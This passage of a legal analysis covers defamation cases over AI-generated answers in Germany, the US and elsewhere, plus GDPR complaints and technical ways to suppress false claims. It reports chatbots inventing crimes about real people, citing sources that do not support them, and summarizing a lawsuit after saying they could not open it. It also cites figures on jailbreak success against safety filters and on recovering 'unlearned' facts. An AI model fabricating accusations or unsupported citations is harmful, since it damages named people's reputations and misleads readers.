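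The judges followed the Munich court in treating the answers as new statements that Google could check against their sources. Because they also relied on the two complaints, they, like the Munich court, did not have to decide whether Google would have been liable before the doctor wrote to it. Google's refusal closely resembled its reply to R.S. in 2010. The outcome would probably have been the same under the autocomplete ruling.

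The court said that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, the AI would have concluded that the statements were false. This reasoning is doubtful because language models often agree with a user who contradicts them, so their agreement is poor evidence that the user is right. A dishonest trader could use the same method to remove a justified warning. It would have been safer to open the source pages and see which professor they were about, as the Munich judges had suggested.

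The user also contributed more than in a typical autocomplete case, because the colleague had typed *Freistellung* as well as the doctor's name. But that word at most raised the question of whether the doctor had been released from his duties. It did not refer to a crime, and the claim of a conviction came entirely from the AI confusing two people.

### Google's position and the appeals

Google does not accept the Munich ruling. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews and that the vast majority provide accurate information. In a statement to Reuters, reproduced by So, Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way the feature displays web content.

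That describes the facts fairly, but it doesn't answer the publishers' claim, since they had asked the court to stop particular false statements. A low error rate is more relevant to how much checking a court can reasonably demand. If mistakes are rare, a duty to investigate each complaint should be manageable.

Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, but no ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December. The appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court and end there, because German procedure does not allow a further appeal to the BGH in interim injunction cases. The same limit applies in Berlin and Frankfurt, where it is unclear whether the losing claimants appealed. The BGH could rule on any of these disputes only if one of the parties went through full proceedings.

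The Hamburg and Aachen courts issued orders rather than judgments. A defendant first challenges such an order by filing an objection with the court that issued it, and there is no fixed deadline. The legal database entry for the Hamburg order lists its finality as unknown. Pfitzer's account of the Aachen case, published three weeks after the order, mentions no challenge by Google.

The Hamm case is a full action, and the judges gave permission to appeal to the BGH. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the case as not final in June 2026. If Aesthetify pursues the appeal, it would normally go to the BGH panel that handles unfair competition, not the one that decided the autocomplete case. That panel could uphold the ruling on the ground that a business is responsible for its own advertising, without deciding whether Google must check an AI Overview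 before anyone complains.

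## How are chatbot defamation suits being decided in the United States and other common-law countries?

Claimants in Hamburg, Munich and Aachen won injunctions without proving fault. American claimants mostly want damages, so they have to prove fault, and they usually have to find someone who read the false statement. Eugene Volokh counted nine such suits by June 2026 in *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. Most of the earlier ones were dismissed or quietly settled, often before a judge had ruled on anything important, according to Bloomberg Government.

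| Case | What the AI wrote | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host stood accused of embezzlement | Win for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Dismissal refused, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, federal court in Illinois | An author was serving a life sentence | Dismissal refused in part, September 2026 |
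| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state was suing a solar company | Back in state court, January 2026 |

OpenAI won and Google did not, largely because the judges ruled at different stages. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to support the claim. Summary judgment comes after discovery, in which both sides exchange documents and question witnesses, and by then the claimant needs evidence.

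### A journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

Mark Walters hosts a radio show about gun rights and was a media spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the foundation. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link he had given it and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed, according to a commentary from the think tank AEI. It later produced a summary anyway, in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that this was made up.

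OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's output does not count as publication. According to Haynes Boone, the court refused without giving reasons, so its ruling gives other judges no guidance on that argument. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

The judge first considered what the words meant. She held that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" would not have taken the output as fact, according to passages quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, he had seen repeated warnings, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information, and he had not believed the output.

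This combines two questions that are easier to judge separately. Riehl's disbelief is an excellent reason to think that Walters' reputation was not harmed, but a weaker reason to say that a sentence about embezzlement did not accuse anyone of it. If a newspaper printed the same sentence and its only reader knew it was false, the newspaper would still have made an accusation, though a harmless one.

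The second ground was fault. Walters' lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that invents false statements about people, the ABA Journal reported. Cason answered that publishers are not negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes, since under that rule OpenAI could not operate ChatGPT however careful it was. The BGH had been similarly reluctant in 2013 to impose a duty that would make autocomplete unworkable. Walters also had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

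The plaintiff might have done better with the narrower criticism that ChatGPT summarized the document after reporting that it could not open it. An expert could have testified about whether OpenAI could have prevented this, and at what cost. The only expert evidence on OpenAI's precautions came from the company's own witness, who called them industry-leading.

Cason also classed Walters as a public figure because he claimed 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment of his show. He therefore had to prove actual malice, and she thought OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed the opposite. The post on Goldman's blog warns that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it. General efforts to reduce errors are also poor evidence about a particular error that a company knows of and does not correct. Nobody had notified OpenAI of an error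 about Walters before Riehl read the summary.

The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not made the retraction request that Georgia requires before a claimant can seek punitive damages. The law firm Quinn Emanuel described the decision as reassuring for developers "but on narrow grounds". The ruling comes from a trial court, and few future cases will involve a reader as well informed as Riehl or a claimant who concedes that he lost nothing.

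### How much should a warning count?

Walters compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not" before passing on the story. He argued in a brief, described in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), that libel law would look very different if a few disclaimers were enough to avoid liability. He lost, but his objection, which resembles Volokh's point about newspapers, is sound for general disclaimers.

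ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not read the document it went on to summarize, which gave him a specific reason to distrust the summary. A general disclaimer that AI can make mistakes gives no such reason, because it appears under every answer, true or false. According to the AEI commentary, the ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' problems. That would be a good result if they responded with specific warnings, but a company looking for the easiest way to apply the ruling would just repeat the general disclaimer more often.

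James Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*, sued Google after its AI Overviews stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and then that he was serving it for murdering three women. One overview cited Wikipedia, but Keene says the article contained no such claim. In January 2026, Google argued in court that because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not take the overviews as fact, according to Mealey's (2026).

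Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. He treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a factual dispute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). So Google will need evidence of what was on the screen. The Munich court had found no warning in the overviews it examined.

An AI Overview is harder to defend this way than ChatGPT was in 2023, even with a disclaimer on every page. Riehl chose to use a chatbot and argued with it, while someone who types a name into Google may not have asked for AI output and sees it above the results of a search engine they have used for years.

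### Twenty-two statements about Robby Starbuck

The most detailed American court opinion concerns Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist from Tennessee who sued Google for $15 million in October 2025. He had already sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), so of the two suits, only the one against Google could still produce a precedent.

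Starbuck's dispute with Google began in December 2023, when he learned that its chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him that day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. That month Google merged Bard into Gemini, its newer AI product. According to his lawsuit, Google's legal department received written complaints from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

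Starbuck is suing over 22 statements dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Google's AI allegedly wrote that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had abused an ex-wife (who does not exist) and that he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says that it also invented sources for its claims. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reported a Google spokesperson's response that the issues mostly concerned Bard hallucinations the company had "addressed in 2023". That description doesn't fit statements from 2025. The Bard episode matters mainly as evidence of what Google knew.

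On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages.

To show publication, Starbuck relied partly on output from Google's AI indicating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe a system that he accused of constantly producing false statements. Adams replied that she could not assume its output was always false, and she thought it at least possible that the AI tracked its users and had counted correctly.

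The figure is probably worthless, because a language model can answer a question about its own readership even if it has no access to any records. Even a correct total would not show which of the 22 statements anyone saw. Adams filled that gap by inference because she had to read the allegations in Starbuck's favor. Discovery should produce better evidence. Google may have logs, and Bloomberg Government notes that a federal court has already ordered one AI company to preserve its users' records.

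Starbuck also described two people who approached him in 2025. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other seemed to believe that he had been at the Capitol. He did not name them, which Adams accepted for now, but his own lawyer told her that they would eventually have to be identified and questioned. These two readers could help his case more than the 2.8 million doubtful ones, but only for the statements they read.

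Google cited Walters and argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone believed the statements. Adams said that Delaware law requires a claimant to show only that a reader would understand the words as defamatory. She also refused to consider Google's disclaimers yet, because she had no evidence of their wording or of who saw them.

On damages, Google relied on Tennessee law, which does not presume that a defamatory statement caused harm. Adams found that even under that law, emotional distress can be enough without financial loss. Starbuck had described death threats and fear of an attack on his family over crimes he had not committed.

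Adams did not decide in this opinion whether Google had defamed anybody. Under Delaware's pleading rules, a claim can proceed if success is possible, while federal courts require success to be plausible. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with Volokh, calls Delaware's rules unusually permissive. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. It did not rely on Section 230, and Adams does not mention the statute.

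### Whose state of mind counts?

Actual malice requires knowledge that a statement is false or recklessness about whether it is. A language model has no state of mind that a court could examine, and Volokh, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, says that the knowledge has to be the company's. Adams was stricter, requiring Starbuck to eventually prove by clear and convincing evidence that the people at Google responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, which knowledge scattered across the organization would not establish.

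At a newspaper, those people are usually a reporter and an editor. Nobody at Google read the sentences about Starbuck before users did. Google argued that letters to its legal department did not count as notice to the engineers responsible for the AI's output. Adams answered that managing such a system is a team effort and that the lawyers might be part of the team. That is sensible at this stage, because if only the engineers' knowledge counted, a company could avoid having that knowledge by sending all complaints to other staff.

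Starbuck also says Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics the company's executives dislike. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) described this as a chatbot allegedly ratting out its maker. Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before discovery. It deserves little weight, because the supposed confession has the same weakness as the count of 2.8 million users, and a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether it is biased has a fair chance of getting a yes. The court in Aachen made a related mistake when it thought Google could have tested a complaint by putting it to the AI.

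The letters are much better evidence of what Google knew, if they identified the same accusations that the AI later made. Neither side gave them to the court, so Adams could assume that they did. If the letters were only about Bard's white-supremacist story, they would not show that anyone at Google knew about the invented shooting.

Notice of an error can help a claimant more against an AI company than it usually does against a newspaper. A complaint that arrives after a newspaper is printed doesn't show that the editor knew of the error at publication. But each chatbot answer is a new communication to a new reader, so a complaint about one answer gives the company notice before the next. If Tobin Marrask sends the operator court records showing that he never pleaded guilty to anything, and the model repeats the false claim a month later, the company can no longer say it had no reason to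 doubt it. Volokh argues in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that a company could be liable even under the actual malice standard if someone alerts it to specific falsehoods that its software regularly produces and it doesn't take prompt and reasonable steps to stop them. White & Case lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government expect courts to treat inaction after notice as evidence of recklessness.

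Keene has rebuilt his case around this idea. He says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologized for an "unknown error". His amended complaint, filed on 14 October 2026, adds later overviews. One allegedly repeated on 15 June 2026 that he was serving a life sentence. Others called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Keene denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin.

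Keene has to prove actual malice because the court treats him as a limited public figure, someone who is public only in connection with certain subjects. The repeated claim about a life sentence helps him most, because it is close to what he had complained about a year earlier. The gun-dealing claim is new, and although a company that knows its model has been wrong about someone has reason to suspect whatever else the model writes about them, general suspicion is not knowledge that a particular statement is false. Google may therefore be liable for the error it failed to fix but not for the ones that replaced it.

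### A solar company and its lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is in a stronger position than the three men. Its sales staff noticed customers canceling in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Google's AI Overviews had included a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. The company says no such lawsuit existed and none of the pages Google cited mentioned one.

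The complaint, filed in March 2025, describes individual losses. On 5 March, a customer brought up the supposed lawsuit and canceled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. Walters had no comparable evidence that someone had read the statement, believed it over a denial and acted on it.

Wolf River also appears to be a private figure, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). If so, it would have to prove only negligence to recover its proven losses. Its lawyers must still show which precaution a careful company would have taken, which Walters failed to do. They could start with the citations, since anyone who checked the overview against its sources would allegedly have found no lawsuit in them. The Munich court thought Google could do this check automatically.

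The company's damages figures are harder to believe. In a March 2025 letter, it told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in the previous year, and by June it estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. It will have to separate customers who left because of the overview from those who left for other reasons. The letter did help the company keep the case out of federal court. Google had 30 days to ask for a federal court to hear the case after learning from the letter that more than $75,000 was at stake, but it waited until June. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts, without ruling on whether Google had defamed anyone.

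When Wolf River's executives typed the company's name into the search box, autocomplete also suggested mentions of a legal settlement, according to a New York Times report quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). An overview and a suggestion could easily reinforce each other, since customers who read about the supposed lawsuit would search for it and add to the query log. If the suggestions become part of the dispute, the court may have to decide whether Google is responsible for both texts or only for the overview its model composed.

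Some suits allege that AI distorted real information rather than inventing it. In Battle v. Microsoft, Bing allegedly merged information about two people with similar names. The two suits that Volokh reported in June 2026 allege that AI summaries overstated accusations in published documents, a complaint newspapers often face. American law generally protects a fair and accurate summary of an official document, even if the accusations in it are false, so those two cases may depend on how much the summaries exaggerated. They are easier to try than Starbuck's because a judge can compare each summary with the document.

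### Have American judges used the autocomplete rulings?

Adams cited no autocomplete cases. She mostly cited ordinary defamation cases about newspapers, broadcasters and employers, along with Walters. The published accounts of Cason's ruling do not mention an autocomplete case either. The courts in Munich and Hamm, by contrast, had to explain why the BGH's 2013 autocomplete decision did not help the defendant.

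The Americans had little autocomplete precedent to cite. The main American ruling on suggested search terms, from New Jersey in 2014, rested on Section 230, which was not at issue before Adams. The New Jersey court did not address what a suggestion means or what the company knew. Foreign cases such as *Duffy* would not have helped Google's lawyers, because the Australian judge in that case held that Google was a publisher after it had ignored a complaint.

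Those cases would have been useful to Starbuck because the judges looked at what the company's staff did after a complaint. But an Australian judge does not have to find actual malice, so *Duffy* could at most have helped Adams decide whether an operator is responsible for publishing the words. On that issue, Google disputed only whether third parties had received the words.

### England, Ireland, Australia and Canada

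No UK court had ruled on AI-generated defamation by November 2025, according to the UK Human Rights Blog. English claimants would not have to prove that the defendant was at fault, which is the main problem for claimants in the American suits. They would still have to meet the serious harm test, which for a business means serious financial loss.

Walters would probably have lost in England as well. Nataly Tedone, writing for the media-law blog Inforrm, thinks a claimant would struggle to prove serious harm if one person read the statement and did not believe it. An English court's reasoning would probably differ, however, because English judges settle on a single meaning for a hypothetical reasonable reader. Riehl's private knowledge would therefore affect the assessment of harm but not the statement's meaning. A later claimant could then prove serious harm by showing that a reader believed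 the chatbot, and the company could not rely on Riehl's skepticism to argue that its product never states facts. Tedone also expects disclaimers to lose force as people come to trust AI more.

It is less certain who published the statement. An AI company could cite *Metropolitan*, the 2009 case in which Google was not held liable for a search extract because its software had produced the extract without human involvement. But the extract was text that someone else had written, while a chatbot's model composes the sentence. If the lack of human involvement still protected the company, a false accusation could reach thousands of people without having a publisher, and a court is unlikely to accept that.

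The company would also have trouble using the defence of innocent dissemination. British and Irish legislation denies it to the author of a statement, and Australian legislation denies it to the author or originator. A search engine's operator can argue that the engine only selected a phrase that users had typed. A language model's operator would have to argue that the model's statement has no originator, or that the originator is the person who asked the question. The second argument might work where the user supplied the accusation.

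In Australia, the publication rule seems to favor claimants because it does not depend on what the publisher knew. *Defteros* protected Google when it linked to someone else's article, but a chatbot generates the text itself, and if it invented the accusation, there is no article to link to. In Canada, an AI company could expect no more help from *Crookes v Newton*, which also concerned links.

Canadian law offers a defence of responsible communication to people who publish on matters of public interest and try diligently to verify what they publish. It was designed for journalists and others who make inquiries before they publish. An operator whose system generated an accusation without checking anything could not show such diligence. An operator whose system compared each claim about a named person with its sources would have a better argument, even if an error got through.

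Under Hong Kong's *Fevaworks* test, an AI company might count as a subordinate publisher of a sentence that its own software wrote, because nobody at the company knows the gist of a private answer before it appears. That result would be strange, and a judge would have good reason not to apply the test to software that writes the text itself, because the court devised it for a forum where other people posted.

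Time limits could matter as much as any of this. An English claimant normally has one year from publication to sue. If a publisher repeats substantially the same statement to the public, the year usually runs from the first publication. A court would have to decide whether an answer given to one user is a statement to the public, and whether a reworded version is substantially the same. Someone who discovers in 2027 that a chatbot has been generating a defamatory statement since 2025 would want each answer to count as a new publication. French judges ruled for Google on a similar question in 2017, after an autocomplete suggestion disappeared and came back.

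## What must a provider do once someone complains?

Google refused to act when the doctor in Aachen complained about AI Mode, and it was under a court order 27 days after his first message. *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, a note on the case by the law firm Löffel Abrar, says the court did not hear Google before issuing the order. The doctor's message and his lawyer's letter had been Google's only chances to settle the matter without a court.

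An operator that ignores a credible complaint runs a serious risk of liability unless Section 230 protects it. Courts differ on how clear the violation must be and how much the operator then has to do.

| Text at issue | How clear must the violation be? | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete suggestion (BGH, 2013) | A possible violation is enough to require a check | Remove it if unlawful and prevent similar ones |
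| Search result (BGH, 2018) | Obvious at first sight | Stop showing it |
| Faked video on a Meta platform (Frankfurt, 2025) | Clear from a specific complaint | Remove it and find posts with the same meaning |
| AI Overview (Munich, 2026) | A possible violation is enough to require a check | Compare it with its sources and stop false claims |
| Chatbot answer about an American public figure | The company must know or seriously suspect that it is false | Correct it, or risk a finding of actual malice |

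### What should a complaint contain?

In the two publishers' case, LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), Google objected that their complaint had not explained why most of the statements were untrue. The judges still expected Google to compare the overview with its sources. A complainant in Munich therefore has to identify the text and say what is wrong with it, but does not have to prove the whole case in the first letter.

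Courts can expect more from someone who complains about another user's post, because the host often cannot check it. OLG München held in *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (2026) that a social network may have to stop a user from running a fake profile, but only after the victim objects in a suitable form.

The same distinction would be useful for AI text, although the Munich court did not draw it. If Tobin Marrask complains that the overview mentions a fraud conviction, an employee can confirm in minutes that none of the linked pages mention one. If he says the customer reviews behind the overview are lies, the operator can reasonably ask for invoices or correspondence.

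Complaint forms can be hard to use for generated text. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people who report illegal content to a host are supposed to give its exact location, usually a web address. A chatbot's answer often has no permanent address, and the next user may get a different answer. Pfitzer advises complainants to save screenshots showing the search terms, date and time. Löffel Abrar suggests running the query several times to show that the false claim recurs.

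### How quickly must the operator act?

None of the rulings in the table sets a deadline in days. Google won the half of the Cologne case about *Betrug* because it acted quickly enough. In the Munich case, it took 22 days to ask the publishers for more information, and a similar overview had appeared in the meantime. Claimants have to act quickly too, because a German court can refuse an interim injunction to someone who has waited too long.

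An operator can withdraw the text while it investigates the complaint. Users lose almost nothing if a suggestion is hidden for a week. Google could switch off AI Overviews for searches on a person's name and still show the ordinary links. A chatbot has no list of links to show instead, so its operator would have to refuse questions about the person or block the particular claim.

### The same accusation in other words

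German courts have long applied the same-core rule (*Kerntheorie*), under which an injunction covers the statement it quotes and any other statement with the same essential content. A newspaper barred from writing that Marrask "pleaded guilty to fraud" also may not write that he "admitted swindling his students." It may still report that customers complain about his refunds, because that is a different accusation.

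The rule was mainly useful against publishers trying to get around an order. A language model's wording varies even when no one is trying to evade an order, so without the rule an injunction against it would be nearly useless. LG Hamburg's *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025), the order about Campact, forbids the underlined words of one Grok post replying to one user. Read literally, the order would let Grok repeat the same claim in different words.

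The Munich order lists eight claims about one publisher and seven about the other, and reproduces the overviews that contained them. Google objected that the order was too vague because it did not specify the search terms. The judges considered the reproduced texts precise enough, so the ban does not depend on what a user types. But the ban refers to AI Overviews, so Google could dispute whether it also covers the same claim in AI Mode.

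A German court can issue an injunction without finding fault, but it can impose a fine for breaching one only if the provider was at fault. If a model repeated a forbidden claim in an unexpected way, Google could defend itself by showing what it had done to prevent this, and the dispute would then largely be about those technical measures.

The law is less settled on how far an operator must look for rewordings before a court orders anything. The headnotes to BGH's *Urteil vom 14. Mai 2013* (2013), the autocomplete ruling, require the operator to prevent "such" violations once it has received a complaint. Courts have been developing a similar duty for social networks. In March 2025 Frankfurt's appeal court ruled for Eckart von Hirschhausen, a doctor and television presenter whose face appeared in faked videos. MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video* reports that after one complaint,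 the host must also block equivalent posts without waiting for another complaint. His lawyers at SKW Schwarz call this a legal milestone, although it was decided in urgent proceedings.

The same court had already ruled against Meta over a meme about the politician Renate Künast. According to Titelschutzanzeiger, it allowed an appeal to the BGH on whether and when a host must check for posts with the same meaning. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may order a host to remove equivalent posts, but only if the host can recognize them without assessing each one itself.

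That limit suits a social network that searches for copies of an existing post. A chatbot operator has to block sentences that have not been written yet, and recognizing them takes some judgment. But the limit protects hosts from monitoring what other people write, so there is less reason to apply it if a court has found that the chatbot's sentences are the operator's own.

### How can an engineer remove one claim?

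An engineer can put an unwanted autocomplete suggestion on a blocklist, but a language model has no list of sentences to block. The available methods act on the finished answer, the model itself, or stages in between.

The crudest method is to stop the software from writing the name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Ars Technica, 2024) found that several other names had the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery that he had helped expose. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. A name filter blocks every rewording of a false claim, but also every true statement that names the person or anyone else with the same name.

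A more precise filter uses a second model to read each answer and withhold it if it says, in any words, that Marrask has a criminal record. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known figures for this technique, from filters meant to keep a chatbot from giving dangerous information, mainly about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of prompts designed to defeat the chatbot's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the chatbot took 23.7% more computing power. People asking about Marrask are not usually trying to defeat a filter, which should make the task easier. But an operator would need to keep a separate description of each forbidden claim, and the filter would have to let through a sentence saying that reports of his conviction are false.

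If the answer draws on web pages, the operator can also change the text it supplies to the model. Search can greatly improve accuracy when a model lacks the information to answer. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, its model GPT-4o answered about 38% correctly without search, while a version with web search reached 90% in 2025. Those answers can be looked up, but answers to questions about private people often can't. Retrieved pages can also cause the error. In Munich and Aachen, the cited pages were about someone else and contained nothing to correct. The operator would have to record that those pages do not concern the complainant, or exclude them when somebody searches for that name.

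A provider can also check a draft against its sources before showing it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences written by four AI search products. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) built a small model, *MiniCheck*, that checks whether a document supports a sentence. Its accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported sentences, was about 75%, roughly the same as GPT-4's.

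A checker that is right 75% of the time is not accurate enough to check everything. If 100 out of 10,000 sentences are unsupported, and the checker is equally accurate on supported and unsupported sentences, it would catch 75 of the bad ones and wrongly flag 2,475 good ones. Today's models are much better than those of 2024, but the same arithmetic applies whenever errors are rare. A complaint makes checking far easier because it tells the operator which claim to look for. The operator can reasonably withhold a doubtful sentence about Marrask's criminal record, even though withholding a quarter of everything would be impractical.

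Engineers can also try model editing, which adjusts some of the model's internal numbers, or weights, so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96% partly because their tests fed the model pieces of the correct answer. Edited models that had to write answers unaided succeeded 38.5% of the time. Old answers can also survive an edit. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) reported recovering supposedly deleted facts 38% of the time, although its attacks allowed several guesses.

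Unlearning is further training intended to make a model lose certain knowledge while keeping its other abilities. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, and the models regained 88% of their earlier accuracy on the others. An ordinary user cannot retrain a company's chatbot, but the company might undo its own unlearning by accident. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. The models still had 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, and 83% after quantization, a routine compression technique that makes models cheaper to run.

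These studies also tested facts that the models had learned, but a model may never have learned the claim that Marrask was convicted. If it generates the accusation anew each time, there may be nothing to unlearn. An engineer could instead teach the model that he has no criminal record, but it might still invent a lawsuit or a bankruptcy.

For now, then, an operator will do better to control what the model reads and what the user sees than to rely on changing the model. It also has to test the result. If the false claim appeared in one answer in 1,000, and the answers were independent, it would take 2,995 clean answers in a row to be 95% sure of having caught it:

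0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05

Marrask cannot run that many tests by hand, but it can automate them. It should vary the questions and repeat the tests whenever it updates the model, since an update can bring back an error.

### Can data protection law do better?

People in Europe can also complain under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5(1)(d) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Articles 16 and 17 let individuals ask for correction and, in some circumstances, erasure. The organization normally has a month to respond. The Munich court noted that companies cannot use these rights when it turned to German law for the two publishers.

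Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). In March 2025, the Vienna privacy group noyb filed its *Complaint* (2025) with Norway's data protection authority. noyb wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune (further train) the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results about him.

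ChatGPT had already stopped producing the story by then. According to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb attributed this to an update that made ChatGPT search the web when users asked about people. Holmen and noyb still worried that the model had retained the false information. The experiments on unlearning make that a reasonable concern, although nobody has shown that the model ever stored the story itself. It may never have held any information about him and generated the story when asked.

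In an earlier complaint, from April 2024, noyb objected that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had said that it could block answers about the person but could not correct a single detail. noyb argued that a system unable to produce accurate results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Taken literally, that would stop every chatbot from discussing anyone, since all of them make mistakes. The regulation's duty is to take every reasonable step, which could require OpenAI to filter out a false claim about a birthday or a murder without requiring a model that never errs.

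Neither complaint had led to a decision when noyb last reported on it. The older one went from Austria to Ireland's Data Protection Commission and was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In Holmen's case, noyb had named OpenAI's American company in the hope that Norway would investigate, but by June 2025 the Irish commission had taken over as lead authority. In late 2026, twenty months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending and recorded no step since the handover. The Cross-Border Data Forum suspects that other European investigations of ChatGPT also stalled because OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, which made Ireland responsible for them.

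The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) gives an example of the outcome a complainant may get. A person in the Netherlands complained in October 2023 about OpenAI's response to a request for their data. OpenAI explained that, unlike a search engine, it did not index its training data by person. It could search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but this would miss other mentions of the person. It found no trace of the person's email address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The commission closed the case in May 2025 after hearing nothing further from the complainant.

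That promise does not change the model already in use. It would not help Holmen much with the next model either, because removing true information about him from the training data could leave that model with even less information about him when somebody asks who he is.

A court order can cover what a model contains as well as what it outputs. In LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025), a copyright case, judges prohibited the copying of certain song lyrics both in two language models and in the chatbot's answers. The lyrics were fixed texts that the models had learned, so the court could identify what the models contained. To get a similar order, Holmen would first have to show that the model contains anything about a murder.

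### Will operators remove too much?

The law firm Grünecker thinks the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose statement an AI overview is. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the firm also warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Georgios Gounalakis had the same worry about autocomplete in 2013.

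Bad complaints are common. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from 108 million copyright removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that plainly was not the copyrighted work, and another 28% raised clear doubts about their validity. AI has since made complaining easier. Contacts with Ireland's Data Protection Commission rose 45% in 2025, and officials attributed much of the increase to people drafting complaints with language models, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*.

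Google does not grant every request, however. It reported in 2018 that it had removed 43% of the roughly 2.4 million web addresses that people had asked it to delist under the right to be forgotten since 2014. These figures show that a large company can refuse many complaints when it has a procedure and a legal standard to apply, though they do not show how many of its decisions were right. A smaller company might find it cheaper to block every name that someone complains about.

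Readers lose nothing they could have relied on when Google removes an overview sentence that none of its sources support. But the Munich court's approach to customer reviews makes Google more likely to remove accurate summaries of complaints about dishonest traders, which would deprive readers of useful information. Google could reduce that risk by quoting the reviews and naming the site they came from.

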